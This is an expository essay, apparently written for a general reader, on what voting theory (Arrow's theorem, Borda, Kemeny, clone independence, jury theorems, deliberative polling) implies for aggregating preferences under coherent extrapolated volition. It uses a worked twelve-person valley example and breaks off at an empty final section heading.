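# Combining many people's values into one outcome: what voting theory offers coherent extrapolated volition

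## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a very powerful AI should do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that programmers should not write their own moral principles into such an AI, because they may have the wrong principles and leave no way to correct them. He proposed that the AI should instead do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, to the extent that they would agree.

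Yudkowsky introduces extrapolated volition with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A. A helper who knows where the diamond is and still gives him box A has followed his request without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B. Volition means roughly what Fred would choose if he knew the relevant facts, and extrapolation means working that out from what one knows about him.

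With the diamond, only one missing fact separates decision from volition. CEV goes a good deal further. It concerns what people would want after four changes:

- They know more, as Fred would if he could see into box B.
- They think faster. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see the simple method that another week of thought would have turned up.
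- They are more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would then leave the killing out of Fred's volition.
- They have grown up farther together, since people change one another's minds and nobody forms their views alone in a padded cell.

The word "coherent" adds the condition about agreement. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on an AI alignment wiki, gives the example that nearly everyone, however much they learned, would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, while people might never agree on the best pizza topping. The AI should act on the wish about paperclips and leave the toppings alone. Arbital also warns against making CEV the goal of anyone's first advanced AI, because it is too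 complicated a target for anyone to be likely to hit on the first attempt.

Recent writers tend to treat CEV as a precursor to their own proposals. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes it as an early version of indirect normativity, the strategy of giving an AI a method for working out its goal instead of the goal itself. The paper avoids assuming that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. If that caution is right, much depends on what the AI does when people's endpoints differ.

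### Extrapolation and aggregation

CEV has two steps. Extrapolation turns each person's present wishes into extrapolated preferences, which are what they would want after the four changes above. Aggregation, the subject of this report, combines many people's extrapolated preferences into one output that an AI can act on.

Extrapolation may well be the harder of the two. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of aligning AI with people's aspirations, objects that CEV yields no standard of correctness until someone solves the whole extrapolation problem. Even if someone solved it, people might still want different things. Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to remove conflicts that rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses people would rather not have. Nobody knows how much conflict would remain, and he accepted that it might be a lot, and that humanity might not want anything coherent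 at all.

The extrapolation and aggregation steps can overlap. If people "grow up together" during extrapolation, they influence one another before anyone counts their wishes, so some of the combining has already happened. Yudkowsky also left open whether individual votes would appear at all. The AI might instead estimate, with 99% confidence, that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something. Aggregation would still require somebody to decide whether 78% is enough to act on, and whether it matters how strongly the other 22% object.

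Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the design of such a system into standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). In CEV, extrapolation is the measurement step. Baum argues that designers must settle all three before the AI starts. They can't leave these choices to the AI, because any process for making them already counts some people's views and combines them in some way. Baum also searched the literature for earlier discussions of social choice in CEV and found one brief discussion, from 2010.

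### People, options, profile, rule, output

Social choice theory is the formal study of rules that turn individual preferences or judgments into collective ones. It began with the eighteenth-century French writers Condorcet and Borda, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys how AI researchers apply it to the human feedback that shapes language models.

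A small example will do for most of what follows. Twelve people must choose one use for a valley that they share. It can become a nature reserve (R), farmland (F) or a town (T). They rank the three uses like this:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | R | F | T |
| 3 | F | T | R |
| 5 | T | R | F |

The twelve are the *people* and the three uses are the *options*. The whole table, which lists everyone's preferences, is the *profile*. A *rule* takes a profile and returns an *output*, which might be one winning use, a collective ranking of all three, a set of acceptable uses, a draw between them with fixed odds, or nothing. For CEV, there would be billions of people, and the options would be something like possible futures or possible courses of action for the AI.

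The numbers are chosen so that head-to-head majority votes on this profile form a cycle. The table omits, by design, how strongly each person feels and what happens to the valley if the twelve choose nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines a rule as a mapping from profiles to outputs, so two procedures that always give the same results count as one rule. With two voters, two options and no abstentions, there are four possible profiles. A rule can assign the first option, the second or a tie to each, which gives 3⁴ = 81 rules. Three voters have eight possible profiles, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 rules. In the valley, twelve people with six possible rankings each produce about 2.2 billion profiles, and a rule can assign any output to each of them.

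There are too many possible rules to examine one by one, so theorists work with *axioms*. An axiom is a condition on how a rule behaves, usually across all profiles. Anonymity requires that the output stay the same if two people swap ballots. Neutrality requires the rule to treat options equally, so with two options, if everyone reverses their vote, the output reverses too.

The axiom that will matter most is the *Pareto condition*, which requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective preference must rank them the same way. If a landfill is added as a fourth use for the valley and all twelve people put it last, a rule that satisfies the Pareto condition must rank it below the other three. The condition doesn't determine how to rank R, F and T against each other, because people disagree about every pair of them.

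Hardly anyone wants to give up the Pareto condition, but there are cases against it. In one, from the same encyclopedia entry, two men both prefer fighting a duel to not fighting because each overestimates his own chance of winning. Their agreement should count for very little. This is a problem for ordinary voting but much less of one for CEV, because people who knew the true odds could not both overestimate their chances.

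### Rankings, lotteries and utility functions

Each row of the valley table is a *ranking*, an order of the options from best to worst. A standard ranking is complete (the person can compare any two options) and transitive (someone who prefers R to F and F to T also prefers R to T). Real people break these conditions, and extrapolated people might too. An example from Arbital is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Yudkowsky calls such self-contradiction muddle, and wants muddled wishes to carry less weight. Most theorems in voting theory assume there is no muddle.

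A ranking also doesn't show how strong each preference is. Two of the four people in the table's top row might both rank the outcomes R, F, T, while one thinks farmland is nearly as good as a reserve and the other thinks it is hardly better than a town. The usual way to reveal this difference is with a *lottery*, a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holiday destinations, and it works the same way for the valley.

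Suppose one of the four can choose between farmland for certain and a lottery that gives the reserve with probability p and the town otherwise. This person takes the lottery if p is close to 1, takes the farmland if p is close to 0, and is indifferent at some point in between, say p = 3/4. If we assign the town 0 and the reserve 1, the lottery at that point is worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so farmland must be worth 3/4 as well. A neighbour with the same ranking who is indifferent at p = 1/10 values farmland at 1/10.

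These numbers form a *utility function* if the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's number times its probability. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences over lotteries meet a few consistency conditions has such a function.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Giving the town 1 and the reserve 5 would have put farmland at 4, since 4 is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. The new function is four times the old one plus one, and it represents the same preferences. So would a function made with any other positive multiplier and any other added constant. A utility function therefore shows how strong a person's preferences are only relative to that person's other preferences.

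So nobody can simply add up the twelve people's numbers. One neighbour may see the three uses as ranging from terrible to wonderful, while another with the same utility function finds them all fairly bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* compares equating Alice's 10 with Bob's 10 to equating an A in differential equations with an A in basket weaving. Putting people on a common scale requires a further assumption, and CEV needs one if it is to take the strength of people's wishes into account.

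### What CEV asks of a rule

Yudkowsky did not write down axioms. Still, his descriptions of CEV imply four tests that a candidate rule has to meet:

1. It counts strength of wish as well as heads.
2. It can stay silent, returning no output where people's wishes do not fit together.
3. It makes blocking an action easier than starting one.
4. People can replace it with something better.

Arbital explicitly supports the test on strength. It says CEV is "not necessarily a majority vote", because a few people with a strong preference may counterbalance many with a weak one. The test on silence has equally firm support. Yudkowsky considers it a serious design error to force a confident answer out of an inadequate procedure. If a young AI finds people's wishes too chaotic, he wants it to leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down. For the test on blocking, he wants the AI to be conservative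 about "yes" and listen carefully for "no", and he gives an informal "coherence rule" for weighing support against opposition. The test on replacement comes from his view of CEV as a starting point, meant to find out what arrangement people would want in its place, which might be a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all.

These tests already exclude majority rule, the most familiar rule. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible profile, satisfies anonymity and neutrality, and is positively responsive. Positive responsiveness means that extra support never hurts an option and that one person changing sides is enough to break a tie. Suppose the twelve vote only on whether to build the town, and building it takes nine votes. Blocking is then easier than starting, as CEV requires. But the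 town is not built whether seven people vote for it or seven vote against it, which breaks neutrality. Suppose instead that either building or banning the town takes nine votes, and that the rule otherwise gives no output. If the vote is six to six, there is no output, and there is still none after one person changes sides, which breaks positive responsiveness. Neither violation is a serious fault (a jury that presumes innocence also breaks neutrality), but they mean that May's argument for majority rule gives CEV no support.

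Some of the tests are less settled than others. Within days of drafting the paper, Yudkowsky decided that his rules about agreement and opposition belonged to a pleasant future society and not necessarily to the AI's starting rule, and he left both versions in the text. He worried about inertia, because a rule that makes blocking easy also makes it easy to block a change of rule. Meeting the third test can therefore mean failing the fourth. He gave priority to replacement, and would let a sufficiently strong win rewrite the starting rule entirely.

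## Combining rankings and Arrow's theorem

If the aggregation step receives only rankings, the obvious way to combine them is to compare the options two at a time and follow the majority each time. In the valley, four people rank the reserve (R) first, farmland (F) second and the town (T) third, three rank them F, T, R, and five rank them T, R, F. Nine of the twelve prefer R to F, seven prefer F to T, and eight prefer T to R, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

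Condorcet described majority cycles like this one in 1785. Each of the twelve people has a transitive ranking, but the majority preference is not transitive. The valley has no *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option head to head. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the twelve vote on R against F and then on the winner against T, they get a town. If they start with F against T, they get a reserve, and if they start with T against R, they get farmland. If an AI worked through people's extrapolated preferences pair by pair, its output would likewise depend on the order of the comparisons.

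### Arrow's theorem

One might blame majority voting and look for a better rule. Kenneth Arrow instead wrote down what a better rule would have to be like, and then asked whether any rule fits the description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their now standard form:

1. *Unrestricted domain.* The rule returns an output for every possible profile of complete and transitive rankings, ties included.
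2. *Social ordering.* The output is always a complete and transitive ranking of the options, perhaps with ties.
3. *Pareto.* If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Take any two options and any two profiles. If each person ranks the two options the same way in both profiles, the collective ranking of those two options is the same in both.
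5. *No dictator.* There is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows for every pair of options in every profile.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options and two or more people (but finitely many). Majority voting on pairs meets all of them except social ordering.

Independence is the hardest condition to grasp intuitively. In the valley, nine people prefer R to F and three prefer F to R. If all twelve changed their minds about the town but none changed their mind about R against F, independence would require the collective ranking of R against F to stay the same.

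### The proof

Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, proves the theorem by asking which groups of people can settle a question by themselves. The same approach can show that any rule for the valley that meets the first four conditions must have a dictator.

A group *decides* R over F if the collective ranking puts R above F whenever everyone in the group does, whatever the others think. A group *narrowly decides* R over F if the collective ranking puts R above F at least when everyone in the group does and everyone else ranks F above R. The same definitions apply to any other pair.

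**Spreading.** A group that narrowly decides one pair decides every pair. Suppose group G narrowly decides R over F, and take any profile in which everyone in G prefers R to T. Now move farmland around in people's rankings without touching how anyone ranks R against T. For people in G, put F between R and T. For everyone else, put F at the top. Then:

- The collective ranking puts R above F, because G prefers R to F, everyone else prefers F to R, and G narrowly decides that pair.
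- It puts F above T by the Pareto condition, because everyone now prefers F to T.
- It therefore puts R above T, by transitivity.

Moving farmland in the rankings changed nobody's preference between R and T, so by independence the collective ranking already had R above T in the original profile. G therefore decides R over T, against any opposition.

A mirror-image argument shows that G decides T over F. Start from a profile in which everyone in G prefers T to F, put R between them for people in G, and put R at the bottom for everyone else. Repeating the two moves from the newly won pairs covers all six ordered pairs of options. (With more than three options it takes a few more rounds.)

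**Shrinking.** If a group of two or more people decides every pair, some smaller group inside it does too. The valley's own table shows why. Suppose the four people who rank R, F, T and the five who rank T, R, F together decide every pair. All nine prefer R to F, so the collective ranking puts R above F. There are two possibilities for the town:

- The collective ranking puts R above T. Only the four want that, and the other eight all want the opposite. By independence, the four get their way whenever people split like this, so the four narrowly decide R over T.
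- The collective ranking puts T above R or level with it. Since R is above F, T is then above F. Only the five want that, and the other seven want the opposite, so the five narrowly decide T over F.

A group's power to decide one pair spreads to every pair, so either the four or the five decide every pair without the rest of the nine. Any group of two or more can be split in two, and the same argument applies.

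By the Pareto condition, all twelve people together decide every pair. Any group of two or more that decides every pair contains a smaller group that also does, so repeated shrinking ends with a single person. That person gets their way on every pair even when the other eleven disagree, so the rule has a dictator. The same argument works for eight billion people, though it takes more steps.

Grossi explains what goes wrong by looking at which groups a rule in effect treats as large enough to prevail. Arrow's conditions imply that if two groups are large enough, the group of people who belong to both must be too. Majority rule does not meet this requirement. In the valley, nine people put R above F and eight put T above R, but only five do both, ranking T, R, F. Transitivity would require T to beat F with the support of those five alone, although the other seven prefer F to T.

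*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) proves a stronger result, that if a rule meets every condition except transitivity, some profile makes its output a cycle through all the options. A cycle among only three options might leave a fourth above them all, but a cycle through every option leaves no best option, no second best, and no ranking that an AI could use.

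### Ways out and what they cost

Every condition does some work in the proof, so each one is a possible way out.

With only two options, majority preferences cannot form a cycle, and May's theorem shows that majority rule is the only rule satisfying anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. To see why, suppose twelve people split six to six. If everyone reverses their vote, the split is still six to six. Anonymity requires the same output for both votes and neutrality requires opposite outputs, so the output must be a tie. If one person then changes sides, positive responsiveness means the side they join wins, and further changes in that direction cannot undo the win. The majority therefore always wins. But an AI choosing among possible futures has far more than two options, and turning that choice into a series of two-way votes brings back the agenda problem.

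The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles disappear if only *single-peaked* preferences are allowed. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be put in a line so that each person has a favourite point on it and likes options less the farther they lie from that point on either side. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three bears choose the temperature of their shared porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible, Mama as cold as possible, and Baby likes warm best and cold least. All three rankings fit the line from cold to hot, and warm wins because it is the median bear's favourite.

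The valley's preferences fit no such line. With three options, a line exists only if there is an option that nobody ranks last, since that option can go in the middle. In the valley each of the three uses is somebody's last choice. The five people who rank T, R, F spoil the natural line from least built-up to most built-up, because they put farmland, the middle option, at the bottom. If those five ranked the uses T, F, R instead, farmland would beat the reserve 8 to 4 and the town 7 to 5. It would win even though only three people put it first. (Black's result assumes an odd number of people. With an even number, ties can still break transitivity, and adding one fictitious voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking repairs this.)

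The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1966 that majority preferences are transitive under a weaker condition than single-peakedness. For every three options, there must be one that everybody agrees is not the best, or not the middle one, or not the worst. To rely on either condition, somebody has to know that people's preferences will satisfy it. Arrow assumed an unrestricted domain because people choose a rule before they know the preferences it will be applied to, and the designers of CEV are in much the same position.

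Most familiar voting rules for three or more options drop independence. Borda's rule, for example, gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place. In the valley, R and T tie at 13 points and F gets 10, so there is no cycle. Now suppose one person who ranks R, F, T decides that a town would be better than farmland and switches to R, T, F. T then has 14 points and beats R, although nobody has changed how they rank R against T.

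Arrow defended independence partly by arguing that we can observe people's preferences only among options that are actually available. This argument has little force for CEV, since a process that could work out what people would want on reflection could presumably also work out what they would think of unavailable options. The political theorist Gerry Mackie has argued that the condition also excludes too much. In the 2000 US presidential election, it was reasonable to compare Gore with Bush without asking what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln. But independence also forbids asking, when comparing the two, what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

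Another defence of independence is that rules without it give people a reason to misreport their preferences, which matters less if the AI does not rely on ballots. Of these ways around Arrow's theorem, dropping independence probably gives up the least for CEV, but the outcome then depends on which options are listed. If farmland were never on the list, Borda's rule would give the valley to the town, by 8 points to 4. For CEV the options are possible futures, and there is no natural list of those.

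**Weaker outputs.** A rule could return an incomplete ranking, which is close to Yudkowsky's view that the AI should stay silent where wishes conflict. Keeping the ranking complete and relaxing transitivity only for ties gains very little. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that every rule this allows is an oligarchy, in which a fixed group gets its way whenever its members agree. Any member who prefers A to B can also stop the collective ranking from placing B strictly above A. To avoid privileging anybody, the group would have to include everyone, which would give each of several billion people a veto.

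One could also object that extrapolation produces only one profile, so it should not matter how the rule would treat others. The economists Ian Little and Paul Samuelson made this objection to Arrow's theorem in its original setting. Little saw no reason why, if tastes changed, the new social ranking should resemble the old one in any particular way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that the theorem does not limit someone who cares about a single profile. Later theorists proved versions for that case, but they had to assume that a rule treats any two pairs of options alike if people's preferences over them show the same pattern. Such a rule could not favour taking from the rich to feed the poor over taking from the poor to enrich the rich, if in both cases the giver objects and the receiver approves.

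For CEV the objection is only partly right. It weakens the case for independence, which constrains how outputs at different profiles relate. But the designers still have to plan for more than one profile, because they must write the rule before they know which one will turn up. The AI's estimate of people's extrapolated preferences would also contain errors, so the designers would want to know how small errors change the output.

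### Could reflection remove the cycles?

Restricting the profiles looks more promising for CEV than for ordinary politics, because extrapolation changes people's preferences before anyone combines them. If reflection made the profile single-peaked, there would be no majority cycles. People would need to agree on the dimension along which the options differ, which political theorists call *meta-agreement*, but not on which option is best. For example, people who learn about power stations might come to see that gas is cleaner than coal but costs more, and that wind is cleaner and more expensive still. They could then place the three in the same order, from cheapest and dirtiest to most expensive and cleanest, and still disagree about which to build.

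Several theorists have proposed that democratic discussion has this effect. List, Luskin and colleagues tested the idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), using data from nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public and invite its members to spend a weekend discussing an issue. Participants get balanced briefing material, talk in small moderated groups, question panels of experts, and answer the interview questions again at the end. The nine polls had between 132 and 343 participants each and covered thirteen issues, with three to five options per issue.

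The measure was the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit one line. If everybody fits, the share is 1. In the valley it is 0.75, because nine of the twelve rankings fit a line with the reserve in the middle. The results depended on how much public attention an issue had already had:

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
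| Low (electricity policies in Texas, sharing of tax revenue around New Haven) | 7 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Moderate (goals for Texas electricity supply) | 3 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| High (New Haven airport, Australian head of state, British monarchy) | 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The average rise over all thirteen issues was 0.10. The largest was on tax revenue around New Haven, where the options run naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing and the share rose from 0.52 to 0.80. The effect seems to come from the discussion and not from the passage of time. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, analysed an experiment inside the New Haven poll in which half the participants discussed tax revenue first and the airport second, and the other half did the reverse. In both halves, most or all of the movement on tax revenue came while that group was discussing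 it.

Two of the findings are encouraging for CEV. First, rankings became more orderly without people agreeing more on the best option. That agreement, which List and colleagues measured by how concentrated the first choices were, rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. Second, the participants who knew most by the end moved most. On the ten issues with usable knowledge questions, the share whose rankings fit a common line rose by 0.15 on average in the better-informed half and by 0.05 in the other half. If knowing more moves people towards a common line, then extrapolation, which supposes that people know far more, moves them in the right direction.

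These polls are still weak evidence about extrapolated people. All thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the weekend, so deliberation had no cycles to remove. The study found movement towards a condition that would prevent cycles, but no issue reached it, and the final shares ran from 0.33 to 0.81. Shares in that range don't rule out a cycle. The valley has one with a score of 0.75, which equals the average for the three high-attention issues before deliberation.

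Those high-attention issues also most resemble the questions on which extrapolated people might still disagree, since the public had already argued about them at length. On these issues, the overall share did not change, but it rose by 0.08 among the better informed and fell by 0.11 among the rest. These results are compatible with the hopeful view that more learning would eventually bring everyone into line, but three issues are very little evidence.

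People who spend a weekend discussing an airport can come to see the choice along a single line, such as how many flights there should be, but possible futures for humanity differ in freedom, equality, comfort, risk, the treatment of animals and much else. Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield showed in the 1970s that when options vary along several dimensions at once, majority voting usually has no stable winner. For extrapolation to help there, people would have to converge on one way of trading off all of these things, which would itself be a large moral agreement.

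Finally, reflection might make matters worse. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated deliberating groups and found that deliberation can create irrational group preferences when participants are strongly biased towards their own opinions. Extrapolation would remove stubbornness that people would rather not have, but some people might endorse their firmness and hold a religious or moral conviction more securely after reflection.

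So the polls give some reason to expect fewer cycles on narrow questions, where people mostly lack information and a natural scale already exists. They give very little reason to expect all of humanity's extrapolated preferences to fit on a single scale. Even if those preferences did fit, majority voting would pick the median person's favourite regardless of how strongly people feel, which fails one of CEV's own tests.

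### The 2011 exchange on LessWrong

The remaining way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to give the rule more information than rankings. *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (lukeprog, 2011), a short LessWrong post, proposes this for CEV. It supposes that an AI has already extrapolated everyone, and that their beliefs have converged but their preferences have not. The AI still needs one utility function, which must meet four conditions: no dictator, the same decision whenever the choices and the utility function are the same, Pareto, and independence of irrelevant alternatives. By Arrow's theorem, the post argues, the AI can meet all four only if people's preferences have strengths as well as an order. The post then suggests that neuroscience has found these strengths. On this view, the brain encodes how much a person prefers something in the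 firing rate of neurons, so preferences have a natural unit, action potentials per second.

The first half of this argument is nearly right, except that rankings are enough when preferences are single-peaked. Most of the objections in the replies were to the second half.

Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the site, answered that few people think Arrow's theorem is the main problem in combining preferences. Economists usually work with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions, and there is no obvious way to choose among the equivalent versions of each person's function before adding them up. Wei Dai thought it morally indefensible to let whichever version a person's brain might use internally determine how much that person counts. lukeprog replied that this problem was beyond the scope of the post and that he had no solution.

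Wei Dai's reply seems correct. Arrow's theorem covers only rules that work from rankings, and CEV was never going to be limited to them. The theorem therefore doesn't refute CEV, but it also doesn't help anyone decide how to compare the strength of different people's wishes.

In other replies, Kaj Sotala suspected that the claim about firing rates was a dangerous oversimplification and asked for a peer-reviewed paper. Scott Alexander worried that this signal measures wanting, when CEV ought to start from something closer to approving. The difference matters because CEV sets aside impulses people would rather not have. Mitchell Porter asked why there should be a unique way to combine personal utility functions, and compared the hope for one to a belief in "the" objective morality.

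A commenter called roystgnr raised a problem that would remain even if the neuroscience were right. If people could modify their own minds, someone could make all their own utilities a hundred times larger. Their choices would stay the same, but their wishes would count a hundred times as much in any sum across people.

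## Choosing a voting rule, with or without chance

Arrow's theorem implies that no rule for combining rankings is perfect. Elections still use dozens of imperfect rules, and an AI that had everyone's extrapolated rankings could use any of them. Each rule has its own faults, and some that hardly matter in a mayoral election matter a great deal in choosing among possible futures.

### Four rules in one valley

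Four well-known rules give these results for the valley, where four people rank R, F, T, three F, T, R and five T, R, F:

| Rule | How it works | Result in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The option with the most first choices wins | T wins with 5, against 4 for R and 3 for F |
| Instant runoff | Drop the option with the fewest first choices, pass those ballots to their next choice, and repeat | F drops out, its three ballots go to T, and T beats R by 8 to 4 |
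| Borda | Two points for a first place, one for a second | R and T tie at 13, F has 10 |
| Kemeny | Choose the collective ranking that agrees with the most individual comparisons | T, R, F, with 22 agreements out of 36 |

Kemeny's rule takes the most calculation. Twelve people each compare three pairs of options, making 36 comparisons. The ranking T, R, F agrees with the eight people who prefer T to R, the nine who prefer R to F, and the five who prefer T to F, so it scores 22. The next best ranking is R, F, T, with 20. In effect the rule overrides the smallest majority in the cycle, the 7 to 5 majority for farmland over the town.

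The town does well here, though in a cycle every possible winner has a majority against it.

The rules disagree more sharply in an example from the economist Peyton Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*. Twenty-one people rank three options: seven rank B, C, A, seven rank A, C, B, six rank C, B, A, and one ranks A, B, C. Plurality elects A, with eight first choices. Instant runoff drops C, whose six ballots go to B, and B beats A by 13 to 8. Borda's and Kemeny's rules both elect C, which is also the Condorcet winner, since it beats each of the others by 13 to 8.

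C is the compromise, which few people love but most find acceptable. Plurality ignores compromises, and instant runoff eliminates them early. This is a serious drawback of both rules for CEV, because people with different ideals would probably share many second choices.

The *Condorcet criterion* is one of two conditions that divide the remaining rules. It requires a rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Kemeny's rule meets it and Borda's doesn't. Condorcet gave an example with 81 voters and three candidates, Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, but Borda's rule elects Paul by 109 points to 101 because of where voters placed Jack.

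The other condition is *consistency*. Scott Garrabrant's *Voting Theory Introduction* (2022) defines it as the requirement that if two separate electorates would produce the same result, they also produce it when combined. Borda's rule and plurality meet this condition. No rule that picks a winner without chance meets both consistency and the Condorcet criterion.

The valley example shows the conflict. Suppose seven people from the next valley join the decision. Four rank the options T, F, R, and three rank them F, R, T. On their own, the seven would choose the town, the first choice of four of them, and the original twelve would also choose the town under Kemeny's rule. But among all nineteen, farmland beats both the town and the reserve by 10 to 9, so any rule that meets the Condorcet criterion must choose farmland.

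According to Garrabrant, nearly every serious proposal that fails consistency also fails *participation*, the condition that nobody should do worse by voting than by staying at home. A rule that fails participation can drop an option because one more person supports it. If an AI using such a rule had overlooked someone, adding that person's extrapolated preferences could move the outcome away from what that person wanted.

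### Near-duplicate options

Suppose planners draw up two versions of the town, one with the station in the east and one with it in the west. Everyone ranks the two versions next to each other, so voting theorists call them *clones*. Of the five people who put the town first, three prefer the eastern version and two the western. The reserve now wins under plurality with four first choices, although nobody has changed their mind about whether to build a town.

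Under Borda's rule, clones help the option they copy. Suppose the planners in the one-town example add a second version of the reserve that everyone likes slightly less than the original, perhaps because it has a worse car park. With four options, a first place earns three points. The original reserve gets 25 points and the town 21, so the inferior copy breaks the tie in the reserve's favour. If the planners had added an inferior copy of the town instead, the town would have won.

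The result is harder to change under Kemeny's rule, but three versions of farmland are enough. Comparisons between the three versions can't affect which use comes first, so we can ignore them. The ranking with the town first, the reserve second and all the farmland last now agrees with 50 individual comparisons. The ranking with the reserve first, then the farmland, then the town agrees with 52. Adding versions of farmland has therefore changed the winner from the town to the reserve, even though farmland wins in neither case.

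*Independence of clones* excludes this by requiring that adding or removing a clone of one option not change whether any other option wins. Instant runoff meets this condition, and so do ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, which also meet the Condorcet criterion. Ranked pairs considers the majority victories from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the valley it accepts R over F, then T over R, and skips F over T, so the town wins. Copies of farmland add more victories of the same size without making any margin bigger, so the rule still considers the victories in the same order.

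Clones are unavoidable when the options are possible futures. Any future has countless variants that differ only by a street name or a tree, and how many are on the list depends on how finely somebody chose to describe the world. Under plurality, Borda or Kemeny, that choice could decide the outcome.

Independence of clones may still not be enough. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) notes that perfect clones rarely occur in a large electorate, because some voter will rank a third option between the two. It measures how far two options are from being clones by the share of voters who would have to be removed to make them clones. With four or more options, the winner under instant runoff, ranked pairs or Schulze's rule can depend on whether a near-clone is included, however small that share is.

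His data are more reassuring. In Scottish local elections, small deliberating juries and figure-skating competitions, the closer two options were to being perfect clones, the less likely removing one of them was to change the winner, especially under rules that meet the exact condition. But elections have a handful of clearly different options, while possible futures vary gradually, so that each is nearly a clone of its neighbours but those at opposite ends have little in common. It is unclear how far his findings apply to them.

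### Votes as estimates of a truth

Why follow majorities at all? Condorcet's answer was that a majority is more likely to be right than a minority. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states its two premises:

- *Independence.* Whether one person judges correctly has no bearing on the probability that another does.
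- *Competence.* Everyone has the same probability of judging correctly, and it is greater than 1/2.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties). Three people who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority about 65% of the time, and five do about 68% of the time. Young considers a hundred such people who split 55 to 45. That split is about 58 times as likely if the 55 are right as if the 45 are, because each of the ten extra votes multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4.

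Young extends the argument to three or more options, assuming that a true ranking exists and that each person compares any two options correctly with probability p, independently each time. If a candidate ranking agrees with s of the 36 comparisons in the valley, the probability of the valley's votes, given that this ranking is the true one, is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(36 − s). Since p is above 1/2, this probability increases with s. The most likely ranking is therefore the one that agrees with the most comparisons, which is Kemeny's.

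Suppose p is 0.6 and all six rankings were equally likely beforehand. The ranking T, R, F then has a probability of about 51%, and the town has about a 55% chance of being truly best, against 33% for the reserve and 12% for farmland. As p falls towards 1/2, the reserve and the town become almost equally likely to be best, which matches their tie under Borda's rule. This illustrates Young's (1988) point in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that Condorcet's method finds the most likely ranking, but Borda's sometimes gives a better estimate of the single best option.

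All of this applies only if there is a fact that people can be right or wrong about. Young says the argument fits groups that agree on the objective and disagree about the means, such as central bankers who all want growth but disagree about interest rates, or company directors who all want profit. In the valley, someone who wants to farm and someone who wants a flat near a station may both be well informed. Neither has made a mistake, so a majority vote has no errors to cancel out.

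The jury theorem is even harder to apply to CEV. If extrapolation works, it removes the disagreements about means, where the theorem applies, and leaves the conflicts of interest and value. Someone who believes in moral truths could reply that the remaining disagreements are errors about those truths, but would also need a reason to think that extrapolated people get moral questions right more often than chance.

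Independence would fail too. People who have seen the same misleading evidence tend to make the same mistake, and the encyclopedia entry treats such common causes as a general obstacle for the theorem. In CEV a single AI would extrapolate everyone's volition, so any systematic bias it had would appear in billions of estimates. The size of the resulting majority would be no evidence against that bias.

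Young also gives an argument for Kemeny's rule that doesn't assume there is a correct ranking to find. The rule meets a weakened form of Arrow's independence condition, which requires that removing the top or bottom option from the collective ranking not change the order of the others. In the valley example, the town still beats the reserve if farmland, the bottom option, is removed. But if the reserve, the middle option, is removed, farmland beats the town. Meeting this condition is a modest merit, and it gives no reason to think that what the majority wants is fair to everyone else.

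### Drawing a person at random

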